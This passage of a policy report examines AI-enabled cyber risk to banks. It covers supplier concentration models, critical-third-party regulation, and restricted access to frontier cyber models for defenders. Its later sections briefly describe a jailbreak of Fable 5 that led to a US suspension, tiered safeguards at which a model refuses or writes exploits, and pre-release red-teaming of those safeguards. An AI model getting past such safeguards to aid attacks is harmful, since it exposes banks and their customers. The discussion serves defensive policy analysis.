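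Each run begins with a break-in at one vendor. Each day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting every other vendor that shares a customer with it, and an 18% chance of recovering by patching. Until it recovers, it can impair the banks it serves, especially those that rely heavily on AI. A badly impaired bank passes losses to the banks that have lent to it, and a lender fails if its losses use up too much of its capital.

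| Starting point | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that fail | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor from the most critical group | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| One from the middle group | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| One from the least critical group | 12 | 0 | About zero |
| One of the most critical, with patches twice as slow | 152 | Not reported | $2,342 billion |
| Two of the most critical at once | 187 | Not reported | $3,021 billion |

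Doubling the patch delay raised the average loss by about 45%. Leytes varied the delay from a quarter to three times its normal length and reports that each added increase did more harm than the one before. Leytes therefore suggests that supervisors negotiate firm patching deadlines with the most important vendors. By contrast, simultaneous break-ins at ten of the least critical vendors impaired only about 27 banks and cost almost nothing. When Leytes let 0.5% of an impaired bank's customers withdraw their deposits each day, the threshold for the worst 5% of losses rose by about 18%.

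The dollar figures are not reliable estimates, and Leytes says that none of them is a forecast. They depend heavily on the assumption that a compromised vendor has a 10% chance each day of infecting each vendor it shares customers with. A vendor shares customers with about 41 others on average and stays compromised for about five and a half days, so it would infect about 23 of them. In the worst group of runs, 43 of the 60 vendors were compromised at the peak. The top row of the table therefore shows what happens when most of the AI vendors fail together. Real intruders often move from a supplier to its customers, but they don't normally get into a second supplier just because the two share a customer.

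The simulation also assumes that impaired computers lead to unpaid debts. A bank whose fraud screening has failed still has its money and can usually pay what it owes, perhaps more slowly. The simulation includes no central bank to lend to it in the meantime. Because an unpatched vendor does damage every day in the model, the results were almost certain to show that delay is harmful.

The paper still offers a way to work out which suppliers matter most, and the answer depends more on the pattern of connections than on the dollar amounts. Supervisors could run the same kind of model on the DORA registers. They would also need records of how past outages affected banks' payments, which invented data can't replace. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks and is therefore part of the industry the paper proposes to regulate.

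### Who pays for prevention and who benefits

Suppose a security measure costs a bank €1 million, saves it €600,000 in expected losses and saves other banks €900,000. The measure is worth €500,000 more than it costs, but the bank loses €400,000 by paying for it. Economists call the benefit to other banks an externality, and it is the main argument for making banks and their suppliers do more than they would choose to.

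Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, turn this into a theorem. A break-in at one institution can spread along a network, and each institution decides how much to spend on prevention. The results are:

- prevention the institution chooses = *b* × *M*
- prevention that is best for everyone = *b* × *z*

Here *b* is larger when attacks are frequent and costly and smaller when prevention is expensive. *M* measures the harm to the institution itself, including harm that spreads to others and then back to it. *z* measures the total harm, so the difference between *z* and *M* is the harm to everyone else, which the institution ignores.

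For example, suppose a bank can infect ten others, with each link carrying a tenth of its own risk and no route back. Its *M* is 1 and its *z* is 2, so it should do twice as much prevention as it would choose. The other ten banks can't infect anyone, so they already choose the right amount. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a required minimum should rise with an institution's reach through the network. A supplier with 194 client banks would have more reach than almost any bank, and supply contracts commonly limit its liability to them after an outage.

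In this model a voluntary agreement among banks wouldn't help, because each bank's best choice is the same whatever the others do. That conclusion is less certain than the basic argument, because it depends on the assumption that risks simply add up. If a bank thinks its own precautions are pointless while other banks are careless, a joint commitment could persuade all of them to spend more, and a trade association might be enough to arrange it.

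One objection is that attackers have good reasons to avoid big shared systems, which are well defended and whose failure would bring police and governments after them. The attacker in South Korea targeted brokers' and contractors' systems instead. Nagaraj and Lee accept this for ordinary criminals. With their illustrative numbers, a thief turns to the shared system only once about 36 users depend on it, but someone who wants disruption does so at about 5. On this view, we can infer little about the risk of sabotage from years of ordinary theft. That is reasonable, but it means that no number of years without sabotage could count against the theory.

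Concentration also has an advantage, because a large cloud company can probably afford better security than a small bank. Spreading banks across many weaker suppliers might therefore cause more break-ins but make the worst one smaller. Suppliers would pass the cost of new rules on to their customers, and small suppliers might leave the market, which would increase concentration.

Rodríguez Fernández nevertheless argues that authorities have to treat these risks at the level of the whole system, because banks run so much of the same software. A supervisor reviewing one bank's recovery plan may be satisfied that the bank could move to a second cloud company in an emergency, but a supervisor considering the whole system would ask whether that company has room for 50 banks on the same afternoon.

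### Overseers for the biggest suppliers

Four sets of rules reach suppliers directly.

| Rules | Who is covered | What authorities can require | Penalties | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU oversight under DORA | 19 designated technology suppliers | Information and inspections; recommendations on how to reduce risks | Daily payments for withholding information or obstructing inspections | First designations in November 2025 |
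| UK critical third parties regime | 9 designated suppliers | Compliance with binding rules, tests, incident reports | Public censure; limits or a ban on serving financial firms | Oversight since 13 July 2026 |
| US Bank Service Company Act | Companies that do certain work for banks | Examination as if the bank did the work itself | Orders from regulators | In force since 1962 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure design, updates, reports of exploited flaws; withdrawal of unsafe products | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Reporting since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |

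For the EU list, the three financial supervisory authorities started with the registers that banks and other firms must keep. They named suppliers including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. One of the authorities leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand documents, inspect offices and recommend changes, for instance to how the supplier installs patches or uses subcontractors.

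The supplier can refuse a recommendation if it explains why. The authority can then make the refusal public, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the service. This threat is weak against a supplier that banks cannot replace, because ordering 50 banks to stop using a cloud service would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

The payments apply only when a supplier withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about the recommendations. They can be charged daily for up to six months, at up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover. A supplier with a yearly turnover of €100 billion could owe about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million in all. That is enough to make most companies respond to requests, but it can't force them to patch faster.

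In Britain the Treasury designates suppliers as critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation. A supplier qualifies if a disruption to its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The Treasury first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). The second group is more specialised. Form3, for instance, provides payments technology.

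Thomas explains in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that British regulators can set binding requirements for these suppliers, including resilience tests and incident reports. The British rules are therefore firmer than the EU's recommendations, although British regulators can't fine a designated supplier. They oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system. According to Wraight, the Treasury expects the number of designated suppliers to stay small, and banks remain responsible for the risks from all their suppliers.

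The regimes are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce outages. The cloud outage of October 2025, which affected many financial firms, came before either list existed. Neither regime sets a maximum time for patching. For now, they add information, such as details about a cloud company's backups that an overseer can learn through an inspection but no single client bank could find out.

Rules can reach some foreign suppliers. BlackRock and Bloomberg are on the British list through their American companies. The EU goes further and forbids banks to use a designated supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months. British and EU regulators have also agreed to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). Suppliers want this cooperation too, since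 they would otherwise have to answer the same questions twice.

Smaller countries have much less leverage over a global cloud company, because it could leave. Adrian and colleagues also report that banks in emerging economies more often rely on small vendors that make custom software and patch it slowly. Rules that cover only a few giant suppliers would miss these vendors, even if one of them ran half of a country's payment software.

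### American examiners at the supplier's door

The United States has no list of critical suppliers like the European ones, but its federal regulators have an older and in some ways broader power. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can examine a company that does bookkeeping, data processing or similar work for a bank as if the bank did the work itself. The law covers suppliers of any size, but in practice regulators concentrate on those that serve many banks, such as the companies that run core systems for small banks.

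Regulators have used the examinations to demand that suppliers fix weaknesses. Hurricane Sandy shut down a centre run by Jack Henry, which processes payments for small banks, and in 2013 regulators reached a formal agreement with the company to improve its disaster recovery. A separate 2021 rule requires suppliers to tell their client banks as soon as possible about any incident likely to disrupt the suppliers' services for four hours or more.

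The Act has two main gaps. First, it covers work done for a bank, which fits a payment processor better than the maker of an operating system that the bank installs itself. Second, the regulator of credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers, lost its power to examine suppliers at the end of 2001, when the temporary authority Congress had granted to deal with the year-2000 computer problem expired.

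### Duties on software makers, and on volunteers

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers the products the other rules mostly miss. It applies to any company that sells software or connected devices in the EU, wherever it is based, and importers must check that foreign products comply. Once the Act applies in full, makers may not sell a product with a known exploitable flaw. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the main components.

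The reporting duty took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must now warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72. A company that sold a product containing PHP would have had this duty in October if it knew that attackers were using PHP2Shell against that product. The duty can't help with zero-days. The reports also create a risk because they describe flaws that may not have a patch yet, so authorities have to guard them well.

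The Act largely excludes services that run only in the supplier's data centre, such as most cloud computing, unless a product needs them in order to work. Other EU security laws cover many of the excluded services.

Volunteers were the hardest case for lawmakers. The Act places no duties on people who write and publish code for free without a business behind it. Fining them would make little sense, and they would most likely stop publishing. The Act instead makes companies responsible for the free components in the products they sell. Companies must check a component before using it, tell its maintainers about any flaws they find, and share any fix they write.

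The Act also recognises open-source stewards, a category between the volunteers and the sellers. Stewards are organisations, typically non-profit foundations, that provide long-term support for free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited flaws to the extent that it helps develop the software. Authorities can't fine a steward for any breach of the Act.

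This is a sensible way to divide the duties, but it may not get many more flaws fixed. A seller whose product contains over a thousand components, the average in Black Duck's audits, can't examine each one closely. If hundreds of sellers report the same flaw to one unpaid maintainer, the maintainer still has to write the patch. The Act encourages sellers to send fixes with their reports, which would help banks more than the paperwork.

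### The gap for AI developers

Neither the British list of nine suppliers nor the list of 19 that the EU named in November 2025 includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Microsoft are on both lists, but for their cloud services. The omission is harder to defend as financial firms come to rely on a few AI providers. Rodríguez Fernández cites a Bank of England survey in which the top three providers supplied 44% of the outside AI models used by British financial firms in 2024, up from 18% in 2022.

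The paper calls for DORA's regime to cover frontier AI developers and for the United States to set up a similar one. It is right that the EU's list of designated providers leaves these developers out, but wrong that the EU had not finished its designations by mid-2026. Adrian and colleagues also want oversight to cover major AI providers and to consider how easily banks could replace one. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for Britain to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has since designated the cloud providers.

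Both laws can cover an AI developer whose service has become critical to banks, without being rewritten. It is harder to decide when a service has become critical. Losing an AI model is a nuisance if a bank's staff can check suspicious payments by hand for a day, but an outage could stop payments if the model screens every one and nobody remembers how to work without it. Authorities could test this by asking banks to switch the model off for a few hours, which would be more informative than counting contracts.

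Designation would also protect banks only from the failure of a developer whose model they depend on, not from criminals who use the same model to attack them. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing criminal misuse. The ESRB notes that the Act applies to developers outside the EU once they put a general-purpose model on the EU market or people use its output there. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including misuse for cyberattacks, and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

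A developer with European customers has much more reason to comply than one that publishes its model's weights for free and has no office, staff or income in the EU.

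## Who should get the strongest AI models for defence?

Banks and criminals can use the same AI models to look for flaws. Developers have therefore let selected defenders use their most capable cyber models first, to give them time to fix flaws before criminals have similar tools. This head start is useful but short. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. Banks that had to wait for access lost part of that time.

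### Choosing organisations or verifying users

Anthropic first gave access to organisations it selected. From April, roughly 50 partners in its Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to scan their own code. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their code would cause great harm, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners were vendors whose software other organisations rely on.

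OpenAI verifies users instead. Anyone can use its GPT-5.5 model, but safety filters block many requests about security. People and organisations that pass the checks of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme get fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains the three levels of access with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites:

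- An ordinary user who asks for a working exploit gets a refusal and an offer of safer help, such as a program that checks for the flawed version.
- A verified defender gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.
- An approved user of GPT-5.5-Cyber can have the model run the exploit against a live system.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often, so it is not much more capable than GPT-5.5. The programme still blocks requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems. Users of the most permissive models need logins that resist phishing.

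A short list of partners is easier to watch, but a private company decides who is important enough to be on it. Verifying identities can admit far more defenders, but it doesn't establish what they will do with their access. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance per year of letting a criminal use its access, through a stolen login or a dishonest employee, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. At that scale some misuse is practically certain, and safety depends on how fast the developer notices it and closes the account.

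Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict access in more similar ways. Organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, through a verification programme, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme now has two levels, Blue for general defence and Red for advanced work such as testing exploits. Access to OpenAI's newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires Red membership and a separate approval, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026).

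OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers because of fears that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests how well models turn known flaws into exploits. Mythos Preview scored about 17% in the spring, though the two test set-ups may have differed.

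### Which banks got in, and which waited

JPMorgan Chase was among the first Glasswing partners in April. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the June expansion added the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network banks use to send each other international payment instructions. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Fifth Third, a regional American bank, received an invitation in June. Broadridge, a technology supplier to much of the financial industry, also received one that month.

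Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said on 1 May that banks "of all sizes" had raised concerns about access to Mythos (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). At the end of May, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England said British banks had yet to work out access.

About a week after Bailey's warning, OpenAI gave nine large British banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool* names Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide among them, and reports that NatWest and Santander already had access under earlier agreements. Rolfe's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity AI Access to Major UK Banks* reports that OpenAI also gave access to selected institutions in continental Europe, Canada and Japan. Japan's three largest banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui, were included, according to FStech's *OpenAI gives Japanese banks access to most powerful cyber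 model*.

Large banks that Anthropic had left out could therefore turn to a competitor within about two months. GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, so the main disadvantage for these banks was probably the delay rather than a weaker model. But nearly all the banks in these announcements are large.

Small banks had to wait longer. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access, to be used over six months, for defenders with few resources, including community and regional banks, water utilities and local governments. The programme starts in the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash.

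### When Washington switched off two models

Anthropic launched two Mythos-class models on 9 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was for approved defenders. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

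Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The government issued the order under its export control powers, which it normally uses to restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply immediately.

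The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and without the government's evidence outsiders can't check its account.

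Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. These were 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, according to Crisanto and colleagues. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, subject to conditions, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with more safeguards, including one that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

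The interruption lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so it probably did little direct harm to banks. It was still a warning to banks outside the United States. They lost a security tool within hours because of a foreign government's decision unrelated to their conduct, and selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back several days before they did. Crisanto and colleagues call this "sovereign access" risk.

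American banks could face a similar problem. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of the people who use their AI tools. A New York bank with foreign engineers on its security team might have to stop some of them from using the model.

A bank can reduce this risk by keeping a second developer's model ready and building its scanning and repair tools to work with either model. But if both developers are American, the US government could still cut off both. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines avoids the problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy the bank already has. It could at least keep basic scanning going.

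### Who should decide?

So far, developers have mostly decided who gets access to their strongest models. They can introduce voluntary limits quickly, and they know their models better than anyone else. But they can drop those limits when a competitor releases a similar model, and they gain publicity from describing a model as too dangerous to sell. They may also favour their best customers when granting access.

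Governments have begun to review models before release. Kutler and Weldon report that by early July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and officials were pressing Meta to do the same. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

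Licensing would go further and make it illegal to release the most capable models without a permit. The US executive order of June 2026 did not introduce it. Licensing would bind every developer in the country to the same published conditions. But a slow licensing office could keep a useful defensive tool from banks for months, and an American licence can't stop a developer in another country from publishing its model's weights.

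Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a clear and fair process set out in law. The June directive strengthens the case for such a process. It was in effect a veto, and no developer could have known beforehand what would trigger it. Nationality was also a poor test of risk, because the order excluded security staff at foreign banks as well as foreign criminals.

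Bailey has asked for testing before release. Independent testers would measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, while the safeguards can still be changed. Even if the testers couldn't block a release, supervisors could use the results to anticipate the kinds of attacks to expect, and software makers could have time to prepare. Bailey also argues that a "single sort of national approach" can't work, because banks in different countries are closely connected. Shared tests would suit that view better than separate national licences.

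Fable 5 is a good example of the limits of testing. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of a model's cyber abilities. The government suspended the model anyway. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that blocks a release over one narrow jailbreak could block almost all releases. A more workable standard would be based on how much a jailbroken model adds to what criminals can already do with other tools.

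### How far behind are the open models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most careful estimate of the head start. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the older closed model that each one roughly matched. It measured the head start as the time between each pair's release dates.

The institute tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with no security training to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience. The institute also ran the models on its simulated networks, including the 32-step one.

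| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

Open-source AI models lagged frontier models by six to ten months for most of 2025, but the gap has since narrowed. In early June 2026, an AISI official put it at five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

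The network results are weaker evidence than the short tasks because they come from only a few networks. But the network tests are closer to a real break-in, so the longer lag there is somewhat encouraging. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a determined attacker might do better. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but safeguards were hardly an obstacle because the testers could just ask again.

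Other testers found a smaller gap. Aspen Digital cites two security companies that tested models on investigating attacks and finding flaws. GLM-5.2 came close to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in those tests, at half the cost. The gap therefore varies a lot between tasks, which is lost in a general statement that open models are "six months behind".

AISI also warned that the past lag can't predict when open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the same lag applied, they would catch up with Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. The ECB's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026), published on 16 November, found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release. Only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests, according to EconoTimes' *ECB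 says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

Chinese open-weight models have also improved since AISI's estimate. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. In preliminary results, it did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the latest closed models, according to Aspen Digital. The lag between open and closed models may not have shortened, because closed models have improved too.

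Releases of closed models can also shorten defenders' head start. Two weeks after OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted teams, it released GPT-6.2 with the same cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026). The article concludes that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That is sensible for planning, but it overstates attackers' access, because those using a closed model still have to get past its filters and avoid being noticed, which they don't have to do with an open-weight model.

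### Cheaper for attackers, slower for banks

Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These amounts are far below Aldasoro and colleagues' estimates for a full attack, probably because developers charge much less for text that a model has already read. In both sets of estimates, DeepSeek costs a small fraction as much as the leading American models.

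The comparison somewhat understates the value of the expensive models, because DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on the network. But on short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker who needs to do only simple tasks across many targets has little reason to pay for a more capable model.

Wendelborn and colleagues argue that banks are at a disadvantage to attackers, at least in the near term. Banks pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they may use them, and decide more slowly because regulators supervise them. Attackers do none of this. For a large bank, whose security budget runs to tens of millions of dollars, slow approval is probably a bigger problem than price. If a bank takes three months to approve a model that is five months ahead of what criminals can download, it has two months left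 to use the lead.

The ECB analysis is better evidence on models and costs than on the number of attacks. According to EconoTimes, the attack database used in the analysis covers publicly reported incidents that are political or involve critical infrastructure, and leaves out much of the ransomware that criminals use for profit. The database's criteria also became broader in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks.

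### Does the head start give banks enough time?

The case for restricting access depends on whether defenders can repair flaws before they lose their lead over attackers. Moody's puts banks' median patching time at 69 days. A lead of four months, about 120 days, leaves 51 days for someone to find a flaw and for the software's maker to write a patch. A lead of seven months leaves about 140 days. Four months is very tight, especially as half of banks take longer than 69 days to patch.

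By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but software makers have been slow to fix the ones Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic says the main constraint is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. If so, having more engineers to write and install patches would help more than restricting the models for longer. Restriction also doesn't prevent attacks that use old flaws or stolen passwords, and the South Korean attacker broke in using cheap, unrestricted models.

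Even so, releasing every model to everyone on the first day would give up an advantage. With restricted access, defenders have a few months to look for flaws that only the best models can find, while most criminals can't. The shortness of this lead is a reason for defenders to use it faster. It justifies dropping restrictions only if making defenders wait does more harm than keeping criminals out prevents.

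When the maker of an operating system or a payment program finds and fixes a flaw, every customer can install the patch, including banks with no access to the model. Anthropic's preference for widely used software is therefore good for banks too. But no supplier will scan programs a bank wrote for itself, such as an old core ledger, or check how the bank set up its network. Banks with a lot of their own code need direct access to the model, and British banks had a legitimate complaint in May.

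Olson pointed out in April, in *Anthropic's Mythos is a wake-up call for everyone, not just banks*, that AISI had found Mythos most dangerous to weakly defended systems, and that smaller firms would need technical help to patch as fast as large banks. Because small banks buy most of their software, giving frontier model access to the companies that run their core systems would probably do more good than licensing a model to each bank. It would probably also help to make prompt repairs a condition of that access.

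The same reasoning favours giving foreign banks early access. If a cyberattack stops a bank in London or Tokyo from paying what it owes, American banks are left short of money too, so making foreign banks wait would also put the United States at risk.

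## How much does sharing information among banks and authorities help?

A bank that gets a strong AI model early can tell other banks what it has learned, and the first bank an attacker hits can warn the rest. Sharing takes few resources and works well against attacks that spread over several days or reuse the same tools, but it does little against an attacker who hits many banks in the same hour. There is very little data on how many break-ins it prevents.

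### What banks and authorities tell each other

Four kinds of information matter here, and each has its own use.

- Banks send each other indicators, which are traces of an attack such as the internet address it came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Another bank can block these quickly, but they soon go out of date.
- Researchers and banks report flaws to software makers. One report can protect every user of a product once the maker has written a patch, but a leak before then helps attackers.
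- Banks report incidents to authorities, which can compare the reports and notice that several banks face the same attacker.
- Firms with early access to strong AI models can pass on lessons, such as how to separate real flaws from false findings. These stay useful for longer because they don't depend on what one attacker did. Australia's banking supervisor, APRA, has encouraged such firms to share what they learn with their peers, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

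### From the first victim to another bank's filters

Suppose someone uses a single internet address to try stolen passwords on Bank A's website for mortgage brokers. The South Korean attacks may have begun similarly.

An analyst at Bank A first has to work out that the failed logins are an attack, not a fault in a broker's software. Managers and lawyers then decide whether the bank may tell anyone. Staff remove customer details from the warning and attach a label that limits who may see it.

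The usual labels for how far information may be shared come from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red information is only for its direct recipients. Amber information may be shared within the recipient's organisation and with clients who need it, green with the wider security community, and clear with anyone. A stricter version of amber limits sharing to the recipient's organisation. This can be a problem for a small bank whose supplier runs its firewall, because the bank may need permission before it can pass a warning to the supplier.

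The warning also has to be in a format that Bank B's computers can read. If it arrives as an ordinary email, someone at each bank has to copy the address by hand. STIX, a common standard, has separate fields for the indicator, the time it expires and how confident the sender is. A companion standard, TAXII, lets computers fetch new entries automatically.

Many organisations exchange such entries through MISP, a free open-source platform whose development is led by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre. A bank can run its own copy and choose which organisations to synchronise it with. The sender marks each entry as suitable for automatic detection or as background only. MISP can also check new entries against lists of harmless addresses, such as those of large cloud services, so that one careless entry doesn't cause hundreds of banks to block their own supplier. It can export rules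 for tools such as Suricata, a network monitor.

Computers do their part of this in minutes, and most of the delay comes from people. The times below are invented, but they give a rough idea of which steps take longest.

| Step | Unprepared banks | Prepared banks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A confirms that the attack is real | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Managers and lawyers approve the warning | 7 hours | None, because they approved this type in advance |
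| Staff remove customer data, add a label and post the warning | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| The platform delivers it | Minutes | Minutes |
| Bank B checks that blocking the address is safe | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Bank B updates its filters | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Total | About 16 hours | About 5 hours |

Suppose the attacker hits ten banks, one every three hours, starting with Bank A. A warning that takes 16 hours arrives in time for the last four banks, and one that takes 5 hours arrives in time for the last eight. If the attacker switches to a new address every 12 hours, the 16-hour warnings protect no banks, while 5-hour warnings from the first bank attacked from each address protect four. If AI agents attack all ten banks at once, even a 5-hour warning comes too late.

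In South Korea, seven firms reported thefts over five days. A quick warning might have helped some of them, although the break-ins may have been closer together than the reports.

AI makes indicators expire sooner. An agent can rewrite malicious code for each victim so its fingerprint never appears twice, and a criminal can rent a new server for a few dollars. Descriptions of attackers' behaviour last longer. The South Korean attacker, the criminal group Storm-3358 and the spies CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda all used ARTEX, so a good description of how it explores a network could help against all three, whatever addresses they used. But a bank can't load a description straight into a filter, because someone first has to turn it into a detection rule and test it. That is slow work for a bank with few security staff.

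### Who passes the warnings on

The best-known channel between banks is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). American financial firms founded it in 1999, after the federal government encouraged critical industries to set up such centres. It is a non-profit funded by its members and now operates in dozens of countries. Members can submit warnings without revealing their names to other members. FS-ISAC's analysts combine warnings from many firms, send out alerts and run exercises. They also publish general advice, some of it on open-source software.

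FS-ISAC can't punish its members, so a bank can admit a mistake to it more easily than to a supervisor. It also can't make anyone share information or act on it, and a bank that isn't a member may hear of an attack late.

Crisanto and colleagues describe groups that several authorities have set up in 2026. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority led the creation of a Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks, in which public and private experts exchange intelligence about threats. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), formed a taskforce with the Association of Banks in Singapore. Its members focus more on methods, sharing ways to use AI for defence and developing guidance on detecting and responding to AI-enabled attacks. Japan's group brings together financial firms, technology companies, government agencies and the central bank to reach a common understanding of the threat.

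Including technology companies in an information-sharing group helps because they can fix flaws that banks can only report. Supervisors can warn the whole industry and coordinate a response, but a bank may hesitate to describe its weaknesses to the people who inspect it. Banks will probably share more if the group promises to keep what they disclose out of inspections.

Anthropic has also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, whose members include central banks, finance ministries and supervisors. This could help countries whose banks have no access to the strongest models. But the briefing is useful only if the details reach the engineers who patch banks' servers, and Anthropic decides how much to disclose.

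### Is Gold Eagle working yet?

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a clearing house for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Its members include the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the heads of the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and CISA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026).

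Gold Eagle is supposed to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans, confirm which reported flaws are real, rank them and help distribute patches. Taking part is voluntary. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that the Treasury's public statements suggest an early focus on financial institutions.

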